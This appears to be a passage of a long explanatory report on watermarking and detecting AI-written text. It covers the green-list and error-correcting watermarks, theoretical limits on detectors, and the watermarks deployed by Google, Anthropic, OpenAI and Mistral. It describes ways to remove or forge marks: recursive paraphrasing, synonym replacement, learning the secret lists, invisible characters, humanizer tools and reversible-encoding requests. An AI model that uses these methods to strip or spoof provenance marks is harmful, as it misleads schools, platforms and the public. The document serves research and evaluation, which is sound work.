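Fernandez and colleagues ran the detector on 100,000 Wikipedia texts, each 256 tokens long, with ten different secret keys, making a million tests on text without a watermark. False alarms were much more common than the z-test predicted, especially at strict thresholds. One ordinary article about a genus of insects repeated the same formatting so often that its score had an apparent probability of 1 in 10²¹ of occurring by chance.

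They corrected the test by replacing the bell curve with the exact coin-toss probabilities and scoring each combination of preceding tokens and current token only once. The false positive rate then matched the theory almost perfectly, even at rates below one in a million. In the follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that skipping repeats corrected the error. Without this correction, short texts needed a z-score threshold close to 4 to keep false alarms to one in 1,000, instead of the 3.09 given by the bell curve.

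Later methods apply this correction while generating text. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (Kim, An and Han, 2026) adapts green lists to models that may choose a token before choosing the one that precedes it. When choosing a token, the method counts each combination once, as the detector will, so repeating a phrase gives no advantage. At its strong setting, it detected at least 96% of watermarked responses at a false positive rate of 1%.

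### Who holds the key?

A developer can publish the hash function so that anyone can run the detector. Schools and social media companies then don't depend on the developer to check text, but an attacker can also see exactly which words to replace. Alternatively, the developer can add a secret key to the hash and offer detection as an online service. The service has to limit queries, since someone could otherwise keep submitting slightly different versions of a text until one evades detection. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suggested using a public and a private watermark together.

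A secret key doesn't fully protect the lists. An attacker who collects enough watermarked text can see which tokens follow a given token unusually often. With the lists learned this way, the attacker could remove the watermark or write text that falsely appears to carry it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion pairs to check, though learning the lists for common words takes much less work.

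Seeding the generator with more of the preceding tokens makes this harder. With a window of two tokens instead of one, there are 125 trillion combinations. But a wider window makes the watermark more fragile. If the seed uses five tokens, changing a single word reshuffles the lists at the next five positions, and about half of the tokens there become red. The paper recommends a window of two or three for the simple method.

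The paper also describes a more robust rule for wider windows. To decide a token's color, the software combines that token with each earlier token in the window, computes a hash for each pair and uses the smallest. Changing one earlier token then affects the color only if that token was in the chosen pair. In the follow-up's tests, a version with a window of four withstood rewriting by another model better than the original one-token method did, and its text was equally varied.

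Even if the lists are secret, outsiders may be able to tell that a model has a watermark. In one test, a model is prompted to choose between words after many different contexts, to see whether its preferences change with the preceding word as they would under red and green lists. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) points out that this test relies on assumptions about the model, and that some natural preferences look the same as a watermark.

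### What an attacker has to change

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, all green under the hard rule, and an attacker who knows the lists edits 200 of them. Each edit can create at most two red tokens, the new token and the one after it, whose list has changed. That leaves at least 600 green tokens, so z is at least (600 − 500)/√250, or about 6.3, well above the threshold of 4. The attacker needs about 219 edits to get z below 4. Someone who doesn't know the lists creates only one red token per edit on average, so 200 edits leave z at about 19.

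The soft rule gives less protection because it produces fewer green tokens. If 800 of the 1,000 tokens are green, close to the share in the OPT experiments, an attacker who knows the lists needs only about 120 well-chosen edits to evade detection.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also attacked the watermark without knowing the lists. They used T5, a smaller language model, to replace randomly chosen words in 200-token texts with alternatives that fit the context. Detection at z = 4 fell from 98.4% to 81.9% when T5 replaced 10% of the tokens, and to 35.3% at 30%. Replacing 30% also tripled the text's perplexity. A better language model could do less damage to the text. Paraphrasing whole passages weakens the watermark further, although longer texts may still contain enough of it to detect.

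In another group of attacks, the user asks the model to write in an altered form that is easy to reverse. Once the user reverses it, the final text is missing tokens that the lists depended on. The team considered these the strongest attacks they knew of and proposed training models to refuse such requests.

### Penn's error-correcting watermark

The Penn group took a different approach in *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (Chao, Sun and colleagues, 2024). They wanted a watermark that leaves next-token probabilities unchanged and still survives editing. Dobriban and Hassani were coauthors, and Sun was at the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

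An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some bits arrive wrong. Here the message comes from the previous token, and the software hides it in the next one:

1. Give every token in the vocabulary its own string of bits, usually 16 to 18 long.
2. Take five bits from the previous token and scramble them with a secret string to form the message.
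3. Encode the message as a 12-bit codeword.
4. Generate the next token bit by bit, making its first 12 bits match the codeword as often as the model's probabilities allow.

The fourth step chooses each bit using both the model's probability and the codeword. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 60% chance of being 1. If the codeword has a 1 there, the software always writes 1. If the codeword has a 0, it writes 1 only 20% of the time. Since codeword bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the overall chance of a 1 is still 60%, but the written bit matches the codeword 90% of the time. In general, if q is the model's probability of a 1, the chance of a match is 1 − |½ − q|.

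To detect the watermark, the software decodes each token into a message and compares it with the message that the previous token should have produced. In text without the watermark, each bit matches half the time, so the detector can calculate the exact probability of getting a given number of matches by chance. Deleting a word affects only the comparisons next to it. A related method that tied its codewords to fixed positions detected nothing after the team randomly deleted 20% of the tokens.

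This watermark also needs unpredictable text. If a bit is fully predictable, the chance of a match is 50%, the same as without a watermark. Chao and colleagues proved that if the average entropy per bit is h, the expected share of mismatches lies between (1 − h)/2 and √(1 − h²)/2. The range is 5% to 22% at h = 0.9, and 25% to 43% at h = 0.5. The method isn't distortion-free over a whole text, because the same preceding words always produce the same codeword.

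The team compared the two designs on Meta's Llama-3-8B, using 100 responses to each of ten prompts and a false positive rate of one in a million. The Maryland watermark had δ = 2:

| Text | Penn watermark detected | Maryland watermark detected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens | 34.4% | 14.9% |
| 150 tokens | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| 150 tokens, with 20% replaced at random | 59.0% | 49.8% |
| 150 tokens, with 20% deleted | 67.9% | 64.2% |
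| 150 tokens, translated into Russian and back | 48.6% | 35.5% |

The Penn watermark did better on short and edited texts and had lower perplexity, while the Maryland watermark did better on longer, unedited ones. None of the edits targeted either watermark, so the results don't show how the designs would do against an adaptive attack. Error correction explains only part of the Penn watermark's performance, since a version without it still detected 76.6% of the unedited 150-token texts. *CORE-BREW* (2026) also uses error-correcting codes, for watermarks that carry several bits of information instead of a yes or no.

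The ranking changed on the version of Llama 3 tuned to follow instructions, whose output is more predictable. With the false positive rate relaxed to 1%, Chao and colleagues detected the Maryland watermark in 52.9% of 150-token texts and Penn's in 38.8%. When they reduced δ to 1, which distorts the text less, the Maryland rate fell to 13.9%. The Maryland watermark's lead therefore depended on a bonus large enough to change the model's word choice noticeably.

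## Can AI-generated text be reliably detected?

Three groups in Maryland's computer science department gave different answers to this question in 2023. Feizi's group proved a limit on how well any detector can perform and showed that repeated rewriting defeated existing detectors. Huang's group replied that detection becomes possible once a detector has enough text from the same source. Goldstein's group measured how much text is needed to detect its watermark after people or other models have rewritten the text.

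Feizi and Huang disagreed publicly about detection. In University of Maryland's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?* (2023), Feizi said it was "very unlikely" that anyone would build detectors that reliably identify AI text. Huang thought it was wrong to give up on a detector because of one mistake.

### A ceiling on every detector

Feizi's limit depends on the *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if people and a model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text. If 40% of people's social media posts and 50% of a model's contain an exclamation mark, and no other feature or combination of features tells them apart better, TV is 0.1.

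At any threshold, "the detector flags this text" is an event. Its probability is the true positive rate when the model is the writer and the false positive rate when a person is. These two probabilities can differ by at most TV, so

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rates plotted against false positive rates. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at a true positive rate of TV, climbs in a straight line and reaches 100% when the false positive rate is 1 − TV. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting that triangle from the whole square, which has an area of 1, gives the bound in Sadasivan et al., in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*:

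AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is little better than guessing. The limit is stricter for anyone who needs a low false positive rate:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

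A detector can't exceed these limits, even with more training data or computing power. But the formula doesn't give the value of TV for real writers and models, and nobody can measure it directly because there are far more possible essays than anyone could collect. Feizi's pessimism therefore also depended on a forecast that models would write more and more like people until TV was small.

### Repeated rewriting and forged watermarks

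Sadasivan et al. tested watermarking against *recursive paraphrasing*, in which an attacker has a language model rewrite an AI-generated passage, then rewrite the result, and so on. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works. The attack reduced the detection rate for watermarked passages of about 300 tokens from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers also attacked trained classifiers, detectors that need no training, and retrieval systems, which compare a text with a database of everything the model has written. Some of these detectors resisted the attacks better than others.

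Rewriting helps an attacker only if the text stays good. The group measured quality with human raters, perplexity scores and accuracy on text benchmarks, and found that rewriting did only slight damage in many cases. The random word replacements that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had tried were cruder and did more damage; they could triple perplexity.

*Spoofing* causes the opposite error, in which a detector wrongly attributes a text to an AI model. Feizi's group showed that an attacker could work out a watermark's hidden pattern without access to the detector's internals, then write text that carries it. An abusive message forged this way could damage the reputation of the company that runs the model.

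Spoofing also limits what a watermark's low false positive rate can prove. Text written without the watermark is very unlikely to get a high z-score by chance, which protects honest students from accidental accusations. But a high z-score can't show that the text came from the model, because a forger may have chosen the green words on purpose.

### More text from the same source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accepted the formula but applied it to collections of texts. Their main example was a Twitter account that might be a bot. A single post provides little evidence, but an investigator can collect hundreds from the same account.

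In the example with exclamation marks, about 212 of 530 posts by a person would contain one, compared with about 265 of 530 by the model. An investigator who sets the threshold halfway between these counts would misjudge only about 1% of people and 1% of bots. The difference between the average counts grows in proportion to the number of posts, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. TV between the two collections therefore approaches 1 as posts are added, although it remains 0.1 for a single post.

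Chakraborty and colleagues turned this argument into a sample-size bound. If TV is the distance for a single text and A is the target AUROC, then their proof requires

n ≥ (1/TV²) × ln( 2/(1 − A) )

independent texts. For a TV of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.99, that is about 530. If TV falls to 0.01, it is about 53,000. For any TV above zero, some finite number of texts is enough.

The proof wrongly assumes that the best detector always reaches the upper bound in Feizi's formula. In general, the detector is guaranteed to reach the straight line used to derive that bound at only one threshold. This guarantees an AUROC of only 1/2 + TV/2, where TV is now the distance between whole collections, and raises the safe number of texts in the example from 530 to about 920. The main conclusion still holds because the number still grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single texts.

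The best detector must also know exactly how probable each text is for a person and for the model, because it picks the writer with the higher probability. Nobody has those probabilities for people, so the bound doesn't show that anyone can build a detector with an AUROC of 0.99.

### Why one essay is different from a thousand posts

The simple bound assumes the texts are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues also considered groups of texts, such as sentences on one topic, where each sentence tends to resemble the ones before it. They measured this resemblance with a number ρ, which is 0 when the sentences are independent and 1 when the earlier sentences fully determine the average of the next.

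Dependence adds terms to the required number of texts, and those terms grow with the number of dependent texts. If all the sentences belong to one group, the guarantee holds only when ρ is less than roughly half of TV, or below about 0.05 for a TV of 0.1. The sentences of a student's essay share a subject, a writer and an assignment, so they are unlikely to be that independent.

A longer essay still can't be harder for the best detector to classify than its first page alone, since the detector could ignore the rest. But the theorem doesn't establish how much the extra pages help. A teacher could collect a term's worth of essays instead, but the proof assumes that a collection was written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, and a student may have used AI for only one essay.

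Experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues support the claim about length better than they support the exact bound. The group took 500 passages from a public collection of news articles and 500 from another of Wikipedia paragraphs, and had a model continue each opening. They also tested ready-made detectors on text from several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. As the passages got longer, the detectors' AUROC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9. When a simple classifier received two independent passages by the same kind of writer instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing lowered the scores by about 15%, but they still improved with length.

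The group estimated that the best possible AUROC rises from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word phrases. However, most six-word phrases appear only once in just 500 passages. Two samples of human writing would also share few of them, so part of the apparent difference between people and models may come from the small sample.

### How many tokens a watermark needs

A watermark gives the detector a known rule to check, so the detector doesn't need to know the probability of every text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued in their follow-up study that researchers should therefore measure how much text a detector needs, instead of reporting a single accuracy figure for passages of one length.

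Suppose chance would make a share γ of the tokens green, and after rewriting the share is γ(1 + ε). The number of green tokens above the expected count is then εγT in a text of T tokens. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(Tγ(1 − γ)), gives the z-score. Solving for T gives the length at which the average z-score reaches the threshold:

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

The study used γ = 0.25, so at z = 4 the formula becomes 48/ε²:

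| Share of green tokens left | ε | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 48 |
| 37.5% | 0.5 | 192 |
| 31.25% | 0.25 | 768 |
| 27.5% | 0.1 | 4,800 |
| 25% | 0 | No amount is enough |

If an attacker halves the remaining signal, the detector needs four times as much text. To prevent detection, the attacker has to remove the signal completely. That is hard without knowing the lists, because a rewritten text usually keeps some phrases and long words from the original. A long word often consists of several tokens, so it preserves some of the watermark.

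To test this on people, the team hired 14 graduate students with writing experience and gave them watermarked answers to questions from a Reddit forum. The students were asked to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning and approximate length, and the best rewriters could win one of three $100 gift certificates. The students' versions scored well above the usual standard for an expert paraphrase on an automatic test of how well they kept the meaning.

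The students weakened the watermark more than either of the two paraphrasing models the team tried, but the detector still found it after about 800 tokens (roughly 600 English words) on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. By the formula, a typical text that reaches the detection threshold at that length has a green share of about 31.5%, compared with 25% by chance. About half of the texts would still be below the threshold at 800 tokens, and catching 95% of the texts would take roughly twice as many tokens.

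The two paraphrasing models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and Dipper, which was built for paraphrasing. Each rewrote the text once. With 200 tokens, this lowered the watermark's AUROC from almost exactly 1 by 0.05 to 0.15. With 600 tokens, the AUROC was above 0.9. GPT-3.5 weakened detection more than Dipper did, partly because it shortened the text, often from 600 tokens to 300.

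The team also hid pieces of watermarked text in longer human documents. In one version, only 10% of a 1,000-token document carried the watermark, split into three pieces of about 33 tokens each. The surrounding human text lowers an ordinary z-score, so the team wrote a detector called WinMax that looks for the stretch with the highest score. In the hardest of these tests, it was the only detector that became reliable as the documents grew longer. A retrieval system matched or beat the watermark against paraphrasing but did worse here, because a document made mostly of human text no longer resembles anything in the database.

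These results apply to an attacker without the secret key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledged that someone with the key and a good paraphrasing model could reduce the share of green tokens to exactly the level expected by chance, making the watermark undetectable however long the text is.

### Which claims really conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different test conditions:

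| Group | Amount of text | Attacker | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feizi | About 300 tokens per passage | Rewrites the text repeatedly with a model | Detection at 1% false positives |
| Huang | Any number of texts from one source | None in the theorem, a paraphrasing model in some tests | AUROC |
| Goldstein | Up to about 1,000 tokens | Rewrites the text once, by hand or with a model, without the key | Tokens needed, at 1 in 100,000 false positives for human rewriting |

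Feizi's formula and Huang's bound are consistent. Huang's group used the same formula and showed that the total variation distance grows with the number of texts. Both groups would predict poor detection for a single short text when that distance is small.

The watermark results are also more compatible than they first seem. Recursive paraphrasing can raise the amount of text needed to reveal a watermark well beyond the length of most student essays, but it doesn't refute the claim that enough text will reveal one. If a detector catches 9.7% of rewritten passages at a threshold that 1% of human texts pass, the passages have an average z-score of about 1. The z-score grows with the square root of the length, so reaching the threshold for 1 in 100,000 false positives would take about 5,000 tokens of equally well rewritten text, instead of 300.

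One of three disagreements is over whether the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text will shrink. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out that standard training rewards predictable text, which differs from typical human writing, and that companies want their models to write clear, factual, polished prose rather than imitate a randomly chosen person. Huang's group expected the variety among human writers to be hard to copy.

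The groups also disagree about why detectors fail. Goldstein's group blamed the lack of a known rule for telling the texts apart, not the closeness of the two distributions. Its example was a model that always uses the same random seed and therefore gives only one answer to each prompt. People almost never write that exact answer, so TV is close to 1 and Feizi's formula allows nearly perfect detection. But someone without access to the model would still struggle to detect its text, because they wouldn't know the answer. The example also shows why Huang's theorem is less reassuring in practice than in theory.

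The last disagreement is about whether an attacker can remove a watermark completely. Feizi's group argued that, in principle, a paraphraser could choose freely among all texts with the same meaning and so leave no trace of the original wording. Goldstein's group replied that nobody had demonstrated such a paraphraser, and that even ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) couldn't fully remove the watermark from text written by a weaker 7-billion-parameter model. That was reasonable evidence in 2023, but attackers in late 2026 have far stronger models, so the test is now weak evidence of how much of a watermark would survive.

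Feizi's group later presented its result more cautiously. The 2023 abstract announced an "impossibility result" for sufficiently good language models. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 dropped the word "impossibility" from the abstract and added the subtitle *Stress Testing AI Text Detectors Under Various Attacks*. The abstract now says that the link between AUROC and TV "offers insights into the fundamental challenges" of detection. The new wording is better because nobody can measure the main input to the formula behind that link.

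The practical advice had always differed less than the theorems. In the university's 2023 article, Feizi said that detectors don't have to be foolproof, only harder to break. He also suggested using other evidence, such as verified phone numbers for social media accounts and patterns in how people submit their work.

### Binoculars and the 2026 tests

Goldstein's group also developed a detector for text without a watermark. *Spotting LLMs with Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses two closely related language models, Falcon-7B and a version of it tuned to follow instructions. It measures how improbable the text is according to one model, then divides this by how improbable one model's predictions are according to the other. The division adjusts for unusual topics, which can make even AI-generated text look improbable. Human writing usually has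 a higher ratio than AI-generated text.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested Binoculars and eight other openly available detectors. For each one, they used half of their unaltered human documents to set a threshold with 1% false positives, then took all measurements on the other half. One of their attacks was a single rewrite by Dipper. Four of the nine detectors show the range of results:

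| Detector | AUROC before rewriting | AUROC after | AI texts caught before | AI texts caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.854 | 0.935 | 74% | 68% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, using GPT-Neo | 0.828 | 0.913 | 69% | 59% |
| RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphraser | 0.874 | 0.857 | 24% | 21% |
| Average probability of the text | 0.752 | 0.693 | 21% | 6% |

All nine detectors caught fewer AI texts at the fixed threshold after paraphrasing, some of them far fewer. Shill and Nandi nevertheless concluded that paraphrasing no longer evades most detectors, because AUROC rose for five of the nine. AUROC can rise while a detector catches fewer texts because Dipper leaves its own style on the text and makes the scores more alike. The AI texts that had looked most human become easier to recognize, while some that had been easy to catch drop below the threshold. The table also shows that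 AUROC can be misleading, since RADAR had the highest AUROC of the nine before paraphrasing but caught only a third as many AI texts as Binoculars did.

A single pass through a 2023 paraphraser is a weak attack by 2026 standards. Shill and Nandi cite several studies in which tools built to evade detectors still work. A commercial "humanizer" lowered Binoculars' F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms, from 0.750 to 0.553. When a paraphraser trained by trial and error against detectors rewrote AI texts, detectors caught an average of 0.1% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025), from Feizi's group, tried a related approach that uses a detector's scores to guide the rewriting.

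Simpler changes can also impair detection more than a single paraphrase does. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30% and preserved the meaning better than Dipper did. RADAR's AUROC barely changed, probably because RADAR relies more on style than on the probability of each word. Inserting invisible characters made the simple probability detector flag 98% of human documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Using software to delete the characters before scoring the text brought the false positive rate back to 1%.

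Length affected detection much as Huang's group had predicted. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's rose from 24% to 74%, but it also wrongly flagged 61% of the human texts of that length. Binoculars stayed stable.

The choice of AI model made an even larger difference for most detectors. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but scored 0.43, worse than guessing, on randomly sampled text from MPT, an older model. A single total variation distance for "AI text" would hide these differences. All the documents date from 2024 or earlier, so the test doesn't show how well these detectors work on the models people use in late 2026.

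### False accusations and edited human writing

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested widely used detectors, including commercial ones, on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. The false positive rate was above 60%. Chakraborty and colleagues explain that many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and that people writing in a second language often use simpler, more predictable words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the essays sound more native, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

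More often, editing human writing with AI makes detectors more likely to flag it. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), Saha and Feizi had language models polish human writing. According to Shill and Nandi, light editing raised the share of texts flagged by GLTR, an early statistical detector, from 6.8% to 40.9%. Shill and Nandi also found that after Dipper paraphrased human documents, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%, at thresholds that had flagged about 1% of the originals.

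Some of these may not be mistakes. A paraphrased essay contains a person's ideas in a model's words, and a school that forbids AI-written prose may want to flag it, while one that allows help with grammar would not. Feizi's and Huang's formulas don't cover this case, because they assume that each text comes entirely from a person or entirely from a model. A detector's score doesn't show whether the student or the model supplied the ideas, so it can't show whether flagging the essay was a mistake.

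## What became of text watermarking once AI companies deployed it?

Between August and October 2026, a new European law prompted Anthropic and OpenAI to each announce that they would watermark text, as Google already did with its Gemini models. Unlike Maryland's green lists, Google's and Anthropic's watermarks change the source of the model's randomness but not its word probabilities.

### Same odds, different dice

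Scott Aaronson devised a scheme of this kind while working at OpenAI in the fall of 2022. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he describes it as the first proposal he knows of for watermarking a language model.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. Ordinary software would settle the choice with a random number. Aaronson's scheme works as follows:

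1. Combine a secret key with the last few tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. To anyone without the key, these numbers look random.
2. Raise each token's r to the power 1/p, where p is the probability that the model gives the token.
3. Write the token with the highest result.

If r is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey", the results are about 0.31 and 0.57, so the software writes "grey". The power 1/p favors likely tokens by exactly the amount needed for the software to write "grey" 40% of the time across all possible keys.

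The detector needs the key but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recomputes r for each token in the text. In human writing r averages 0.5. In watermarked text the average is higher (0.66 in this example) because a high r made each token more likely to be chosen. When the model is certain of the next token, that token is chosen whatever its r, and the average drops back to 0.5. Memorized passages and exact code therefore don't carry this watermark, for the same reason that they don't carry a green-list watermark.

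SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, runs a tournament instead. In each round, a secret rule gives every token a 0 or a 1. The software draws two candidates using the model's own probabilities, and a 1 beats a 0, with ties broken at random. The full method uses many rounds. The table compares a single round with the Maryland rule at γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. A "favored" word is one with a 1 or a green one:

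| Secret rule at this position | Chance of "grey", one SynthID round | Chance of "grey", Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Favors only "grey" | 64% | 83% |
| Favors only "overcast" | 16% | 8% |
| Treats both alike | 40% | 40% |
| Average over all keys | 40% | 43% |

Both methods change word probabilities at any one position. Averaged over all keys, SynthID's changes cancel exactly, while Maryland's make the less likely word more common.

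Even a "distortion-free" watermark can reduce the variety of answers. With a fixed key, the same preceding words always produce the same r values, so Aaronson's scheme could give everyone who sends the same prompt the same answer. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which the French AI company Mistral published in December 2026, describes how Mistral restores some of the variety by holding several sets of keys and secretly picking one for each request.

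### Four years from prototype to product

Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested Aaronson's scheme at OpenAI, but the company's leaders decided not to deploy it. By Aaronson's account, they worried mostly that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor without a watermark. He hoped California would solve this problem by making every company watermark its text, but the state's mandate covered only audiovisual content. Google did deploy its watermark, SynthID, in the Gemini app and website and released the code, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open sources AI text watermarking for Gemini*.

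Article 50 of the EU AI Act then required companies that provide generative AI to put effective, machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026, with a transition period for older systems. A code of practice on how to meet it has around 190 signatories, including Anthropic.

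Anthropic said on August 14 that it would use a version of SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark now also covers models from before August, back to Claude Opus 3. On some of these older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. Users can't turn it off, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*.

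OpenAI was more hesitant. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, would reach eligible EU users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex over the following weeks. Developers anywhere who build on OpenAI's models can switch it on.

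### How textGrain compares with Maryland's predictions

OpenAI tested its detector at a target false positive rate of 1%. On psychology texts, it caught about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. It did much worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

These results are close to what the Maryland formulas predict. A 1% false positive rate corresponds to a z-score threshold of about 2.3, so if a detector catches 80% of watermarked passages, their average z-score, including the missed ones, is about 3.2. Doubling the length multiplies that average by √2, to about 4.5, which would put 98% of passages above the threshold. The actual figure of 95% is a little lower, probably because some passages are too predictable to hold a strong watermark at either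 length.

The mark is much weaker than in Maryland's original experiments, where 200-token passages from the small OPT model had an average z-score of about 8.4. But those tests used a large bonus and a model without instruction tuning. Chao and colleagues had found the Maryland watermark much harder to detect in text from a tuned model.

Editing does more damage. iMagazine's *OpenAI znakuje tekst w ChatGPT pod unijny bat* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for 400-token samples in which synonyms replaced some of the words. The Maryland analysis explains why the drop is so steep. If the secret rule at each position depends on the two preceding tokens, a token keeps its signal only if it and both of those tokens survive. When an editor replaces 10% of tokens at random, that happens for 0.9³, or 73%, of them. The last three columns apply this reasoning to the unedited detection rate, assuming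 that every passage starts with an equally strong mark:

| Words replaced | Detected in OpenAI's test | Predicted, no preceding tokens used | Predicted, one used | Predicted, two used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 66% | 85% | 76% | 65% |
| 25% | 17% | 68% | 41% | 23% |

The two-token prediction fits best, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues had recommended a window of two or three tokens for their own method. This doesn't prove that textGrain uses such a window. For example, a replaced word may consist of several tokens, which would also make each edit more damaging.

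On the same assumptions, replacing a quarter of the words leaves about 37% of the original signal. The detector would then need roughly seven times as much text, close to 3,000 tokens, to get back to 92%. Maryland's claim that enough text reveals a weakened watermark may well hold for textGrain, but few emails or school essays are that long.

iMagazine concludes that ordinary proofreading completely neutralizes the mark. That goes too far, since the detector still caught two-thirds of the samples after synonyms had replaced a tenth of the words. But someone who wants to hide the use of ChatGPT can do so with little effort. Aaronson considers easy removal the main technical drawback of his own scheme as well. He sees some promise in watermarks that act on a text's underlying concepts instead of its tokens, although these have no theoretical guarantees.

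### Penn's theory of detection

A company that has chosen a watermark still has to decide how its detector will combine the evidence from each token. Statistician Weijie Su of Penn's Wharton School, Qi Long of Penn's medical school and their coauthors worked out a general answer in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2025.

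The researchers compute a number from each token and the key. In human text, this number follows a known distribution, whatever the person wrote. In Aaronson's scheme the number is r, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Knowing the distribution lets the researchers calculate the false positive rate for any scoring rule. They then derive how quickly the rate of missed AI texts falls as the text gets longer, and look for the rule that makes it fall fastest. Since the detector doesn't have access to the model's probabilities, they choose the rule that does best in the worst case, given a cap on how likely the top token can be.

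Aaronson's detector gives each token a score of −ln(1 − r), which averages 1 in human text and has no upper limit. If the model always chooses between two equally likely words, a value of r close to 1 is twice as common in watermarked text as in human text, so no single token can be stronger than two-to-one evidence of a watermark. But Aaronson's rule gives 4.6 points for an r of 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999, even though the two values are almost equally good evidence. Such high values occasionally occur by chance in human text and add noise to the total. The best score in this case is ln(2r), which levels off as r approaches 1 and heavily penalizes values near 0. In the team's experiments, the rules derived this way matched existing detectors and sometimes beat them.

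Their follow-up, *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2026), treats an edited text as a mixture of tokens that still carry the signal and tokens that look human. Adding up scores dilutes the signal with noise from the edited tokens. In predictable text, much of the remaining evidence comes from the few words that were improbable. When the software writes a word that had a 1% probability, r averages 0.99. The team's test therefore compares the whole distribution of r values with the one expected by chance and looks for an excess of high values.

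The proof establishes the new test's advantage in very long texts. Suppose the share of n tokens that still carry the signal shrinks like n^(−a), and the probability of anything but the top word shrinks like n^(−b). Detection is possible as long as 2a + b is less than 1, and the new test achieves it without needing an estimate of how heavily the text was edited. Adding up scores works only when a + b is less than ½. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the new test succeeds and the sum fails. The theorem describes only a trend as texts grow, so it can't be used to predict how many more 400-token essays a company would catch.

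Mistral's detector also improves on a plain sum by weighting tokens according to their probability. In Mistral's own tests, the detector caught 91% to 95% of watermarked 256-token responses at a false positive target of 0.1%, more than comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain.

### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

The technology writer John Gruber objected to Anthropic's plan on principle. He found it unacceptable for a tool to "sacrifice an iota of clarity, coherence, meaning, quality" for the sake of hidden clues (quoted in Keyvan, 2026, *AI text watermarking and quality loss*).

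Aaronson replied that there was never an original text for the watermark to spoil. A model's answer is already a random draw from a huge number of possible answers, most of them about equally good, and a draw that uses a secret key looks no different to the reader. One commenter on his post suggested that the confusion arose because Gruber had linked to an explanation that demonstrated watermarking with red and green lists, which do change the model's probabilities.

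His objection therefore has some force against the Maryland watermark, which lowered scores on trivia questions and some benchmarks, but much less against a distortion-free one. Anthropic cites Google's comparison of user ratings for Gemini with and without the watermark, which found no statistically significant difference, and a study in which human raters saw no difference in quality. Thumbs-up ratings are too crude to detect a subtle loss of style, so the mathematical argument is the stronger part of the reply. However, it applies only to each choice of word, not to the loss of variety across repeated requests that Mistral set out to fix.

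Less public evidence is available about textGrain. OpenAI published similar benchmark scores for watermarked and unwatermarked text, and iMagazine reports that the watermarked text scored slightly higher on some reasoning tests.

### What a mark shows, and who can look for it

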